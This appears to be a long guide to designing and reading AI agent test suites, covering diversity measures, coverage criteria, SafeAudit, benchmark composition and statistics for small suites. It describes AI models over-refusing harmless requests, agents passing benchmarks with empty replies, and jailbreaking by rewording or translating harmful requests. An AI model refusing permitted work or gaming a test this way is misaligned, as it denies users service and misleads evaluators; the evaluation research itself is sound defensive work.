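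Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They divided diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each property, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that property changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between its ranking and the correct one. Vendi scored 0.77 and is their second choice for general use. They advise against the average pairwise distance, which several alternatives beat on all three properties. No measure responded to only one of the three, so one can't tell from a higher score which of them increased.

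The results also changed with the embedding model. A more serious limit for agent suites is that the researchers tested single sentences, not agent cases with databases and tools. If the tester embeds only the customer's message, the two requests to refund order 5512 are at distance zero. Friedman and Dieng's formula accepts any suitable similarity function, so a tester could compare databases or sequences of tool calls instead, but someone still has to decide which differences count. A suite of nonsense messages could also be very diverse, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

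*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) applies the same tools to failures instead of inputs. It embeds each failed input together with the system's response, groups the failures into clusters, and measures the share of clusters that a testing method reached. This measure is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it requires failures, and the shop's suite produced none.

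### One request in several wordings

Rewording a request looks like the easiest way to add diversity, and it can add more than the mug example might suggest. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared five versions of each: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five chat models, and a language model judged whether each reply gave usable harmful help.

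They then counted the requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one version, and calculated what share of these a tester would find with fewer versions. With one version picked at random, a tester would find 53 percent on average, with two 73 percent, with three 85 percent and with four 93 percent. The single-version figure ranged from 37 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

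No version was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant difference, and most of those were reductions in unsafe replies. Different requests failed in different versions. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 percent of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in another. For two of the models, the researchers also sent the original wording five times at temperature zero. The replies varied, but no request that got a safe reply the first time got an unsafe one later, so repeating cases at that setting did not reveal the failures that rewording did.

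The percentages apply only to these five versions. Together, the five find 100 percent by definition, because the total is whatever they found, and a sixth might find more. Zhou and colleagues call the curve "not a sampling guideline", since the versions aren't a sample from any defined population of wordings. Their conclusion still suggests budgeting for roughly three versions, but the data can't justify that as a general rule. Three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software, so another set of rewordings might overlap less and need more versions to reach 85 percent. The study covered single replies in English and Chinese, not agents with tools.

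Rewording also affected the responses to harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts, between 6 and 18 percent were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. This is a reason for the shop to reword valid refund claims as well as forbidden ones.

### Coverage inside the model

Another way to compare prompts is by how the model processes them. Researchers who tested small neural networks often counted the neurons that at least one test activated. *M³-Test* cites later evidence that raising this count does not always help detect more defects. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure only activity related to safety.

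They first give the model 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and record the activity in its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which this activity varies most. Some have recognizable themes, such as weapons or self-harm. For a test prompt x, the activation along direction j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where vⱼ is the direction, h(x) is the model's activity for the prompt and μ is the average activity for the calibration set. The simplest of the six coverage criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt exceeds a threshold. The others count directions that rank among a prompt's two strongest, levels of activation, pairs of directions active together, clusters of similar prompts, and clusters with a test prompt in the sparse region at their edge.

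To check whether the criteria respond to diversity, Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 harmful prompts that spanned 2, 5 or 10 risk categories. Average RACC coverage was 21.0 percent higher with five categories than with two, and 52.2 percent higher with ten. The neuron-based measures changed little, by an average of −3.9 and +1.1 percent. In a separate test, adding harmless prompts to a suite raised neuron-based coverage by 21.6 percent on one benchmark and 43.3 percent on another, but raised RACC coverage by only 0.8 and 2.7 percent.

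RACC responds to the number of risk categories when the calibration set represents them. The calibration prompts came from the same collections as the test prompts, with the categories balanced, so a suite that spanned all ten categories also resembled the calibration set most closely. In another experiment, the researchers calibrated on only two categories and tested suites that also had two. Coverage was 10.1 percent lower if the suite shared one category with the calibration set, and 25.1 percent lower if it shared none. They take this as a sign that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that a suite scores lower for testing a risk that the calibration set leaves out, which may be the risk that the developer overlooked.

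A prompt can also score high without being useful. In one case study, the prompt that added most to the coverage of pairs was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. Wei and colleagues tested it on open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using prompts that did not involve tools. The method measures activity in response to the prompt alone, so the two requests to refund order 5512 would again look identical, because they differ only in what happens after the agent calls a tool.

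### SafeAudit and the gaps in published benchmarks

Chen, Yan and colleagues take a different approach and treat two failures as different if preventing them takes different rules. Their method, SafeAudit, estimates what a safety benchmark leaves out in four steps:

1. A language model turns every case in the benchmark into a safety rule that starts with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together prevent the unsafe behavior in the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates. The sets in the study had between 7 and 20 rules.
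3. Another model writes new cases for the same tools. It starts by describing 25 ways in which a chain of tool calls could go wrong, then writes 20 cases for each, which makes 500.
4. The agent runs the new cases with the rules in its instructions. The researchers add the rules one after another and drop a case as soon as a judge, also a language model, rates the agent's behavior safe.

The "uncovered rate" is the share of the 500 cases that still end unsafely after the last rule.

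The study examined three benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety, in four environments each, such as email, health or online shopping. The main experiment used agents built on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. SafeAudit's uncovered rate ranged from 5.6 percent, for Claude in a web search environment, to 78.0 percent, for GPT-4o-mini with a set of web utilities. The researchers compared SafeAudit with two other generators, all with a target of 500 cases per environment. One prompted a model for ways the agent could fail, and the other, SIRAJ, generated cases from a list of risk categories. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate of the three in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and agent.

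The rates again varied widely across five other models in five environments of Agent-SafetyBench, from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5 and from 27.8 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. The paper's summary states that SafeAudit finds more than 20 percent of unsafe behavior that existing benchmarks fail to expose. GPT-5's rate was below 20 percent in every environment, so the figure also depends on the model tested.

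The uncovered rate depends even more on the generator. For the same benchmark and the same GPT-4o-mini agent in the health environment, the rate was 20.2 percent with simply requested cases, 21.8 percent with SIRAJ and 69.6 percent with SafeAudit. Some of SafeAudit's high rate comes from its instructions, which tell the generator to "Maximize rule resistance" and to discard patterns that simple rules would block. The simple generator's instructions had no such requirement. The 69.6 percent is therefore not the share of all possible unsafe behavior that the benchmark misses. Nobody has a list of all unsafe behavior to sample from, and the researchers do not claim absolute completeness.

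The choice of judge matters less, but it still affects the results. The main judge was 91.5 percent accurate on this kind of task. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate for email from 56.4 to 45.8 percent and raised the rate for banking from 37.8 to 43.6 percent. SafeAudit outperformed the generator it was compared with under both judges. The comparison between generators is therefore more reliable than any single rate, especially one as low as GPT-5's 6.6 percent, much of which could come from consistent errors by the judge.

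Using rules to measure a benchmark's coverage also makes the result depend on how well the agent follows them. The same benchmark looks thorough with an agent that applies its rules sensibly to new situations but incomplete with one that ignores its instructions, even if the rules describe every danger. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to apply rules in this way. They also checked that the rules don't just make agents refuse everything, and found that success on harmless tasks fell by about five percentage points on average. The order of the rules changed the results somewhat, with standard deviations of 5.2 to 8.8 points in four environments.

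The procedure lowers the rate because it gives the agent a new attempt with each rule and removes the case after a single safe attempt. If the agent fails a case 80 percent of the time and the rules have no effect, the chance that the case survives 12 attempts is 0.8¹², or about 7 percent. SafeAudit would therefore miss many intermittent failures.

The researchers also varied the number of generated cases from 10 to 100 in two environments. The uncovered rate rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as coverage gradually broadening. But the rate is a share of cases, not a count of different failures, so it will normally settle as the sample grows, even if every additional case reveals a new failure. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the generator was running out of new failures to find.

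A second analysis gives better evidence of gaps. A language model classified the remaining unsafe cases by mechanism, position and the detail that separates the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of these cases had a combination that was absent from the benchmark. This share is also approximate, because it relies on the model's classifications and a case counted as new even if only the detail was new. The individual failures are easier to check. In one, the user wanted the agent to handle an invoice using only the information in the email it came in. The agent replied to the right email but took the payment link from another, possibly malicious, conversation. A developer can read that transcript, decide whether the action was unsafe and add the case to a suite, whatever the uncovered rate is.

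## Suites dominated by one type of case

A suite's overall score is an average over its cases, so the most common type of case largely determines it. To see by how much, divide the suite into slices by kind of request. If slice s holds nₛ of the suite's n cases and the agent passes a share pₛ of them, the overall pass rate is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ, with wₛ = nₛ/n

Of the invented shop's 40 cases, 80 percent are allowed refunds, 10 percent are order look-ups, 5 percent are address changes, and 5 percent are forbidden refunds. If a new prompt makes the agent fail half of the address changes, the overall score drops by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, from 100 to 97.5 percent. If the agent failed all of them, it would still score 95 percent.

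The owner also can't tell from a score of 97.5 percent which problem the shop has, because one failure among the 32 allowed refunds gives the same score as one failure among the two address changes. Adding cases of the dominant type makes failures on the rare types affect the score even less. With another 40 allowed refunds in the suite, failing half of the address changes would lower the score by only 1.25 points.

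### When a different mix reverses the ranking

Suppose the shop is choosing between two invented agents. Agent A is better at ordinary requests, and Agent B is better at refusing refunds that the policy forbids:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds | 50% | 90% |
| All other requests | 98% | 90% |
| Overall, with the suite's mix (5% forbidden) | 95.6% | 90% |
| Overall, with the real mix (30% forbidden) | 83.6% | 90% |

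Agent A leads Agent B by 8 points on ordinary requests and trails by 40 on forbidden refunds. The two are level overall when forbidden refunds make up 8/(8 + 40), or one sixth, of the cases. A comes first if the share is smaller, and B if it is larger. The person who chooses the mix therefore also determines which agent wins, perhaps without noticing. The mix can't change the order if one agent is better on every type of case and both run the same cases.

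*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports results in which the order of three models flips in this way. Its suite has 2,000 coding cases of eight types, including bug fixes, new features and deployment. With the same harness, GPT-4.1 scored 13.5 percent on bug fixes, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.1 and Kimi K2 12.7. Over all eight types the order was reversed, with Kimi K2 at 22.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 22.4 and GPT-4.1 at 21.4. These gaps are small enough that chance could account for either order. Claude Sonnet 4 beat all three models on each of the eight types, so it would rank above them however the types were weighted.

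The overall figures also combine different kinds of score. Bug fixes pass or fail based on software tests. For questions about existing code, a language model judges what share of a checklist the answer meets. Test writing is scored by the share of code lines that the new tests run.

### Suites that test only one side of a decision

A suite can be lopsided in a more harmful way if it includes only cases in which the agent should take a certain action. An agent can then score well by always taking that action. In the shop's suite, an agent that pays every refund requested would pass 38 of the 40 cases.

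Anthropic ran into this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot. If a suite checks only that the model searches when it should, developers who tune for a higher score may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included cases where the model should search, such as a question about the weather, and cases where it should answer from what it already knows, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

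Cases like the Apple question are control cases, in which the behavior under test should not occur. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 250 of them, alongside 750 cases that require a tool. In the control cases, the model has the same kinds of tools but should answer directly. In the other cases, the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. Of 19 models, 17 called a tool in at most 1.6 percent of the control cases. The other two, both older models, did so far more often: Llama-3.1-70B in 77.7 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 98.4 percent.

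Without the control cases, Llama-3.1-70B would look weak but not unusual. It handled 62.6 percent of the tool-required cases correctly, slightly less than the 65.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a model a tenth of its size. On the control cases, Llama scored 8.9 percent and Qwen scored 95.2 percent. Soni calls the Llama behavior "Always-Call", but the model seems to call tools at nearly the same rate whether or not a case needs one. It made a valid tool call in about 76 percent of the cases that needed one and in 78 percent of those that didn't.

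Over-refusal tests apply the same idea to safety. If a suite contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. An over-refusal test adds harmless requests, often ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and counts refusing them as a failure. The 250 harmless prompts in the rewording study by Zhou and colleagues worked as over-refusal tests and revealed refusals that the harmful prompts could not have.

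### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Control cases can also reward an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten well-known agent suites for flaws of this kind. In τ-bench, the customer-service suite, 38 percent of the airline cases and 6 percent of the retail cases are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent passes these cases if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes all of them. That agent scores 38 percent on the airline cases, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o.

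WebArena, a suite of web-browsing cases, has a similar weakness. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them marks an empty reply as correct.

The impossible requests still belong in τ-bench, because without them the benchmark wouldn't penalize an agent that grants every request. But an agent passes these cases whether it refuses with a reason or doesn't respond at all. An agent that crashes before its first action would also pass, unless the harness records the crash. A stricter grader could require the reply to tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed and why.

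Changing the number of control cases, which call for no action, does not stop an agent from scoring points by always doing the same thing. If a share c of the cases are controls, an agent that never acts can score up to c, and one that always acts can score up to 1 − c. With an even split, each can score up to 50 percent.

It therefore helps to run a few deliberately useless agents and publish their scores next to the real agent's. Zhu and colleagues call for suitable baselines of this sort in their checklist. For the shop, the agent that grants everything scores 95 percent, which makes the real agent's 100 percent much less impressive. An agent that does nothing scores 5 percent, or 15 percent if the grader checks only the database and not whether customers who asked about an order got an answer.

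### What coding benchmarks consist of

Published suites can be as lopsided as the shop's. Xu and colleagues labeled 2,480 cases from five suites of real software problems: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-rebench. They classified every case as a bug fix. Python accounted for 71.7 percent of the cases, Go for 13.5 percent and JavaScript for 8.7 percent. Only 7.5 percent dealt with security, 3.0 percent with user interfaces and 2.9 percent with databases.

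The figure of 100 percent bug fixes is too high. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu and colleagues say that SWE-bench Pro has four types of task. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the cases in two of the five suites, and the model's labels agreed with human judgment in 95 percent of a sample. The model classified 86.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 56.5 percent of SWE-bench Pro as bug fixes, and nearly all the other cases as requests for new or changed features. Even if the other three suites contained only bug fixes, the share across all five would be about 84 percent.

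Both studies found almost no cases that involve work other than fixing bugs and adding features, such as speeding up slow code, writing tests or setting up deployment. Of the 1,231 cases that Kim and colleagues sorted, only two were neither a bug fix nor a feature request.

Whether this counts as skew depends on what people ask coding agents to do. Kim and colleagues compared the suites with SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. They kept only the 1,589 of its 5,851 sessions that opened with a request to create new code or to debug, and excluded the rest, which fell under six other purposes. They then removed text that a tool or another model had written, which left 718 requests. Of these, 59 percent were bug fixes and 41 percent were feature requests, so SWE-bench Pro's balance between the two is close to real use, unlike SWE-bench Verified's. The comparison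 can't show how much other work the suites should include, because the researchers excluded those sessions.

The suites also underrepresent brief requests. In 88 percent of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, but only 7 percent of the suites' cases are that brief. The other cases add details such as the behavior the developer wants or steps to reproduce the bug, as good reports on a public issue tracker do.

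To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 cases to match the real requests and ran seven models on both versions. Every model scored between 4.0 and 8.0 points lower on the rewritten cases. The casual wording had no consistent effect. For bug fixes, the drop came mainly from leaving out what the program should do instead. That omission alone lowered the scores of the four models they examined more closely by 8.0 points on average. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug made no consistent difference.

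The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per case. The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence for the general decline. The two models' average scores were within about a point of each other on both versions. The shift between them was significant when a case counted as solved if at least two of three runs solved it, but the researchers singled out this pair from 21 possible ones.

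### A 50-case subset from two projects

The cases in SWE-bench Verified come from the code repositories of 12 software projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI now marks the suite as flawed. Raykar (2025) notes in a review of coding benchmarks that more than 40 percent of the cases come from one project, the Django web framework.

Kim and colleagues use a formula that expresses this kind of concentration as an effective number of repositories. If repository i supplies a share pᵢ of the cases, the number is

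1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Twelve equally common repositories would give a result of 12. Because Django makes up at least 40 percent of the cases, the result can't exceed 5.2, even if the other 11 repositories share the remaining cases equally.

Many researchers use a smaller version called SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 cases and needs 5 gigabytes of storage instead of 130. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes it as having about the same distribution of performance, test pass rate and difficulty as the full suite. The paper's appendix lists the cases, 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The effective number of repositories is therefore 2, and no cases come from the full suite's other ten projects.

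Sphinx is over-represented in the small suite, where it supplies half of the cases, compared with less than 19 percent in the full suite. Sphinx, scikit-learn and pytest together account for 95 of the full suite's 500 cases, according to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents.

People who use the subset may not know that it contains only Django and Sphinx cases. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, calls it "a random subset" and lists the full suite's 12 repositories as a key feature. Random selection is effectively ruled out, because even if Django and Sphinx made up 60 percent of the full suite, fewer than one in 100 billion random draws of 50 cases would contain only those two. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a documentation page for an evaluation tool, calls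 the subset "representative".

A subset drawn from two of the suite's 12 projects may well be representative in the properties its designer matched. A careful choice of easy and hard cases can reproduce the average score that earlier agents got on all 12 projects. But a new agent may have different strengths, and then the match may not hold. For example, if an update made an agent worse at numerical code, the full suite could reveal it through cases from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but the subset has no cases from that project.

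Ding and Zhang's own results differ considerably between the full suite and the subset. They developed a cheaper way for an agent to make several attempts at a problem and compared it with the standard method of starting afresh each time. With the same model and harness, the standard method solved 63.2 percent of the full suite and 52.0 percent of the subset, while the new method solved 65.0 and 60.0 percent. The improvement was 1.8 points on the full suite and 8.0 on the subset. The subset has only 50 cases, so 8 points is four cases, and chance could explain much of the difference. But a developer who saw only the subset would have expected a far larger gain than the full suite showed.

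A subset with cases from every project would keep more of the variety, but testers would have to store and maintain the software environments of all 12. Much of the existing subset's saving probably comes from avoiding this.

### Ways to weight the slices, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to publish the result for every slice. Suppose the shop's agent fails one of its two address changes and passes everything else. A line that reads "address changes: 1 of 2" shows where the agent failed. But a slice of two cases can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent, so the shop still knows little about how well the agent handles address changes. With many small slices, some will score badly by chance and raise false alarms. A list of results also doesn't produce a single winner when agents have different strengths.

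Those who need one number can choose other weights. The same result then looks quite different:

| How the shop combines the slices | Weight of address changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By number of cases | 5% | 97.5% |
| By share of real requests (here assumed to be 10%) | 10% | 95% |
| Equally | 25% | 87.5% |
| Minimum of 90% in every slice | None | Fail |

Equal weighting prevents a large slice from dominating the score, but it makes the score depend heavily on a few cases. Each address change now counts for 12.5 points and each allowed refund for about 0.8. The score also depends on how the tester divides the cases into slices. If the shop split its allowed refunds into five product categories, it would have eight slices, and a failed address change would lower the score by 6.25 points instead of 12.5.

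Readers also need to know which weights the tester used. Xu and colleagues describe their overall score as an average across task types. Weighting the task types equally would give Claude Sonnet 4 33.4 percent, but they report 31.8. Their breakdowns by programming language and by area of software also give 31.8, which suggests that they counted every case equally. The three models that switched places rank in the same order either way.

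Weighting each type of case by its frequency in real use gives an estimate of the success rate there. In the RealSWE experiment, the briefer requests lowered the models' scores by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. The overall loss of 6.4 points reflects a nearly even mix of the two. With SWE-bench Verified's mix, the same figures would give a loss of about 8.4 points. This method requires reliable data on real requests, which don't exist for a new product and need continual updating for an established one. It also gives almost no weight to rare disasters. If one conversation in 10,000 involves two customers with the same name, an agent that always confuses them loses 0.01 points.

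Weighting by severity addresses this by counting the cost of each failure. Suppose an ordinary failure costs the shop $5 in staff time and a wrongly paid refund costs $40. In 100 requests with the suite's mix, Agent A from the earlier table would on average fail 1.9 ordinary requests and pay 2.5 forbidden refunds, costing the shop $109.50. Agent B would fail 9.5 ordinary requests and pay 0.5 forbidden refunds, costing $67.50. B costs the shop less even though A scores higher on this mix.

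The difficulty is agreeing on the costs. Here B wins as long as a wrongly paid refund costs more than 3.8 times as much as an ordinary failure, so a rough estimate is enough. The cost of leaking a customer's address would be much harder to estimate, and a developer who wants a particular agent to win can adjust the estimate until that agent wins.

Setting a minimum score for every slice avoids such trade-offs, because no number of easy refunds can make up for failed address changes. But good agents will often miss at least one minimum by bad luck. Suppose a suite has eight slices of ten cases, and the agent must pass at least nine in each slice. An agent with a 95 percent chance of passing each case will meet the minimum in any one slice 91 percent of the time, but in all eight only 49 percent of the time. Larger slices reduce this problem but cost more to build and run. A suite that sets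 a minimum score for each slice therefore also needs to set a minimum number of cases.

For decisions with two possible outcomes, the tester can also write control cases in pairs. In one of the shop's cases, the kettle arrived nine days ago and the customer is entitled to a refund. The paired case is identical except that the kettle arrived 90 days ago, so the deadline has passed. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always gives a refund or always does nothing gets no credit, and one that decides by tossing a coin gets credit for a quarter of the pairs on average.

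Pairs have other drawbacks. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time on each side, independently, passes only 81 percent of pairs, so the score isn't comparable with an ordinary pass rate. Each pair takes two trials to produce one result, and the twins add little variety because they differ in only one detail. Some requests also have no natural twin, such as a customer asking where their own parcel is, which the agent has no reason to refuse.

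### When a lopsided suite is the right one

Not every suite needs to be balanced. A regression suite collects cases that the agent used to fail. If the shop's agent has had 20 problems with refunds and one with addresses, a suite with 20 refund cases and one address case is a sensible record of what to check after each change. An attack suite may consist entirely of attempts to trick the agent, because its purpose is to find tricks that work.

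ToolFailBench is lopsided, with 750 cases that need a tool and 250 control cases. This does no harm, because Soni never combines the two groups into one score, and instead reports separate rates for skipping a tool, ignoring its result, making up information and calling a tool unnecessarily. The imbalance affects how precisely the suite measures each rate, but not what the rates mean.

Results for an attack suite should include the share of attacks the agent resisted, alongside its results on harmless requests. An attack suite can still contain more attacks of one kind than its purpose justifies. If 90 of 100 attacks are variations on a customer claiming to be the manager, an agent that has learned to ignore that claim will resist at least 90 percent, even if it follows instructions hidden in a delivery note.

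Whether a suite's mix of cases is useful or misleading depends on the reader's own work. A team that maintains a Python web framework and wants help with bugs might find SWE-bench Verified's cases fairly close to its own, but a team that writes deployment scripts in Go would learn little from the same score.

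## How much a small number of cases can show

The invented shop's agent passed all 40 of its cases, but an agent that fails now and then can also pass 40 cases by luck. To see how high its true failure rate could plausibly be, suppose that the tester drew the cases independently from some population of situations, and that the agent fails in a share p of them. It then passes one case with probability 1 − p and all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5 percent:

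(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all 40 cases in a test set, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 7.2 percent. For n cases with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

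| Cases, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The bound's 95 percent confidence means that if many testers calculated such bounds for many agents, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rates. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the shop's agent fails less than 7.2 percent of the time, because that chance also depends on how often such agents usually fail.

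The same formula works for each slice of the suite. It gives an upper bound of 8.9 percent for the 32 allowed refunds, 53 percent for the four order look-ups and 78 percent for the two out-of-policy requests. (The rule of three would give 150 percent for two cases, so it is useless for very small slices.) The overall bound of 7.2 percent doesn't rule out a 78 percent failure rate on out-of-policy requests, because they make up only 5 percent of the suite. An agent that wrongly paid 78 percent of them would fail in just 3.9 percent of the suite's cases. In real use, where 30 percent of requests are out of policy, it would fail in about 23 percent of conversations.

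The 7.2 percent upper bound therefore applies only to cases like those in the suite, not to real use. It also assumes that the cases are independent, and related cases provide less information. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that 40 SWE-bench tasks from two code repositories provide about as much information as 26 random ones.

### When some cases fail

If the agent fails some cases, the tester needs an interval around the observed failure rate. Most textbooks start with the normal approximation. For an observed rate f in n cases, the 95 percent interval is

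f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n)

With one failure in 40 cases, the 95 percent normal-approximation interval for the failure rate runs from −2.3 to 7.3 percent, although a failure rate can't be negative. Two other methods avoid this problem. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate instead of the observed one. The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly and excludes any possible rate that would give less than a 2.5 percent chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

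| Failures in 40 cases | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 8.8% | 0 to 8.8% |
| 1 | −2.3 to 7.3% | 0.4 to 12.9% | 0.1 to 13.2% |
| 4 | 0.7 to 19.3% | 4.0 to 23.1% | 2.8 to 23.7% |

These intervals allow for error on both sides, so their upper end for zero failures is 8.8 percent. The one-sided exact bound, which matches the first table, is 7.2 percent with no failures, 11.3 percent with one and 14.9 percent with two.

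Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated results, where they knew the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew the true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and simulated suites of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases. Even with 100 cases, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The bootstrap can't help the shop, because every resample of its 40 passes is also 40 passes.

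The approximation is much less accurate for a good agent than the average of 92.5 percent suggests. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the agent passes all 40 cases about 67 percent of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so a supposed 95 percent interval is right only about a third of the time.

Miller's earlier guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends the normal approximation for suites with many questions. For small suites, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method. They consider the exact interval safe but wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 40 passes out of 40, it gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 7.0 percent. The 7.2 percent bound can't be read as that kind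 of probability. The Bayesian result, however, depends on the starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely.

### Telling two agents apart

Suppose the shop wants to replace its agent with a cheaper one. Both agents should run the same cases, so that the comparison depends only on the disagreements, where one passes and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each has a 50 percent chance of winning any disagreement. The standard check, McNemar's exact test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. If one agent wins all m disagreements, that probability is 2 × 0.5ᵐ. This is 6.3 percent for five disagreements and 3.1 percent for six, so one agent must win at least six to meet the usual 5 percent threshold.

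A suite of n cases therefore can't establish a gap smaller than 6/n, as Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*. For the shop's 40 cases, that is 15 percentage points. When each agent wins some of the disagreements, the lead must be larger to be significant. A lead of seven cases is significant if the leading agent wins seven disagreements and loses none, but not if it wins nine and loses two.

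Srinivasan and Menzies applied such tests to published results from seven agent suites. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a subset with cases from only Django and Sphinx, they compared 34 agent runs on 48 shared cases. The best run cost $170.78. A run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons. Neither was the difference in 40.1 percent of all pairs of runs. On AssistantBench, with 33 cases, the best and worst of the 32 runs were 15.2 points apart. A gap had to be at least 18.2 points to be statistically significant, so no two runs differed significantly.

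This doesn't show that the cheaper agents are as good. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the researchers could say with 90 percent confidence that two agents were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8 percent of the pairs. In most of the unresolved comparisons, one agent could still be considerably better.

A tester can work out in advance how many cases a comparison needs. The usual goal is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the agents differ by g in their success rates and disagree on a share d of the cases, the formula in Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes down to

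n ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The table applies the formula to some invented values:

| True gap | Cases on which the agents disagree | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40% | about 27 |
| 15 points | 25% | about 80 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 460 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,950 |

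The formula uses the normal approximation, so the first figure is somewhat too low. Srinivasan and Menzies ran simulations based on how often real agents disagreed and got similar results for small suites. For an 80 percent chance of being detected, the true gap had to be 20.7 points on the 48 SWE-bench cases and 30.2 points on the 50 airline cases from τ-bench.

Comparing two agents takes fewer cases when both run on the same ones. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired comparison typically needed 2.15 times as many cases as a paired one. Even a paired comparison can need many cases. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new suites should have at least 1,000.

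The shop also can't use this suite to show that a replacement is better, because its current agent passed every case. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes a similar limit in a study of methods that replace a model's answer when it seems unreliable. In one part, the model had made only four errors that a replacement could fix, but the significance test needed six, so even a perfect method could not have shown a significant improvement. Sethi recommends counting the existing errors before running the comparison.

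The suite can show that a replacement is worse, but not reliably. If the new agent's true failure rate on such cases is 10 percent, it has only about a 21 percent chance of failing the six cases needed for significance. But if even one transcript shows the new agent paying the wrong customer, that fault is worth fixing, whether or not the overall result is significant.

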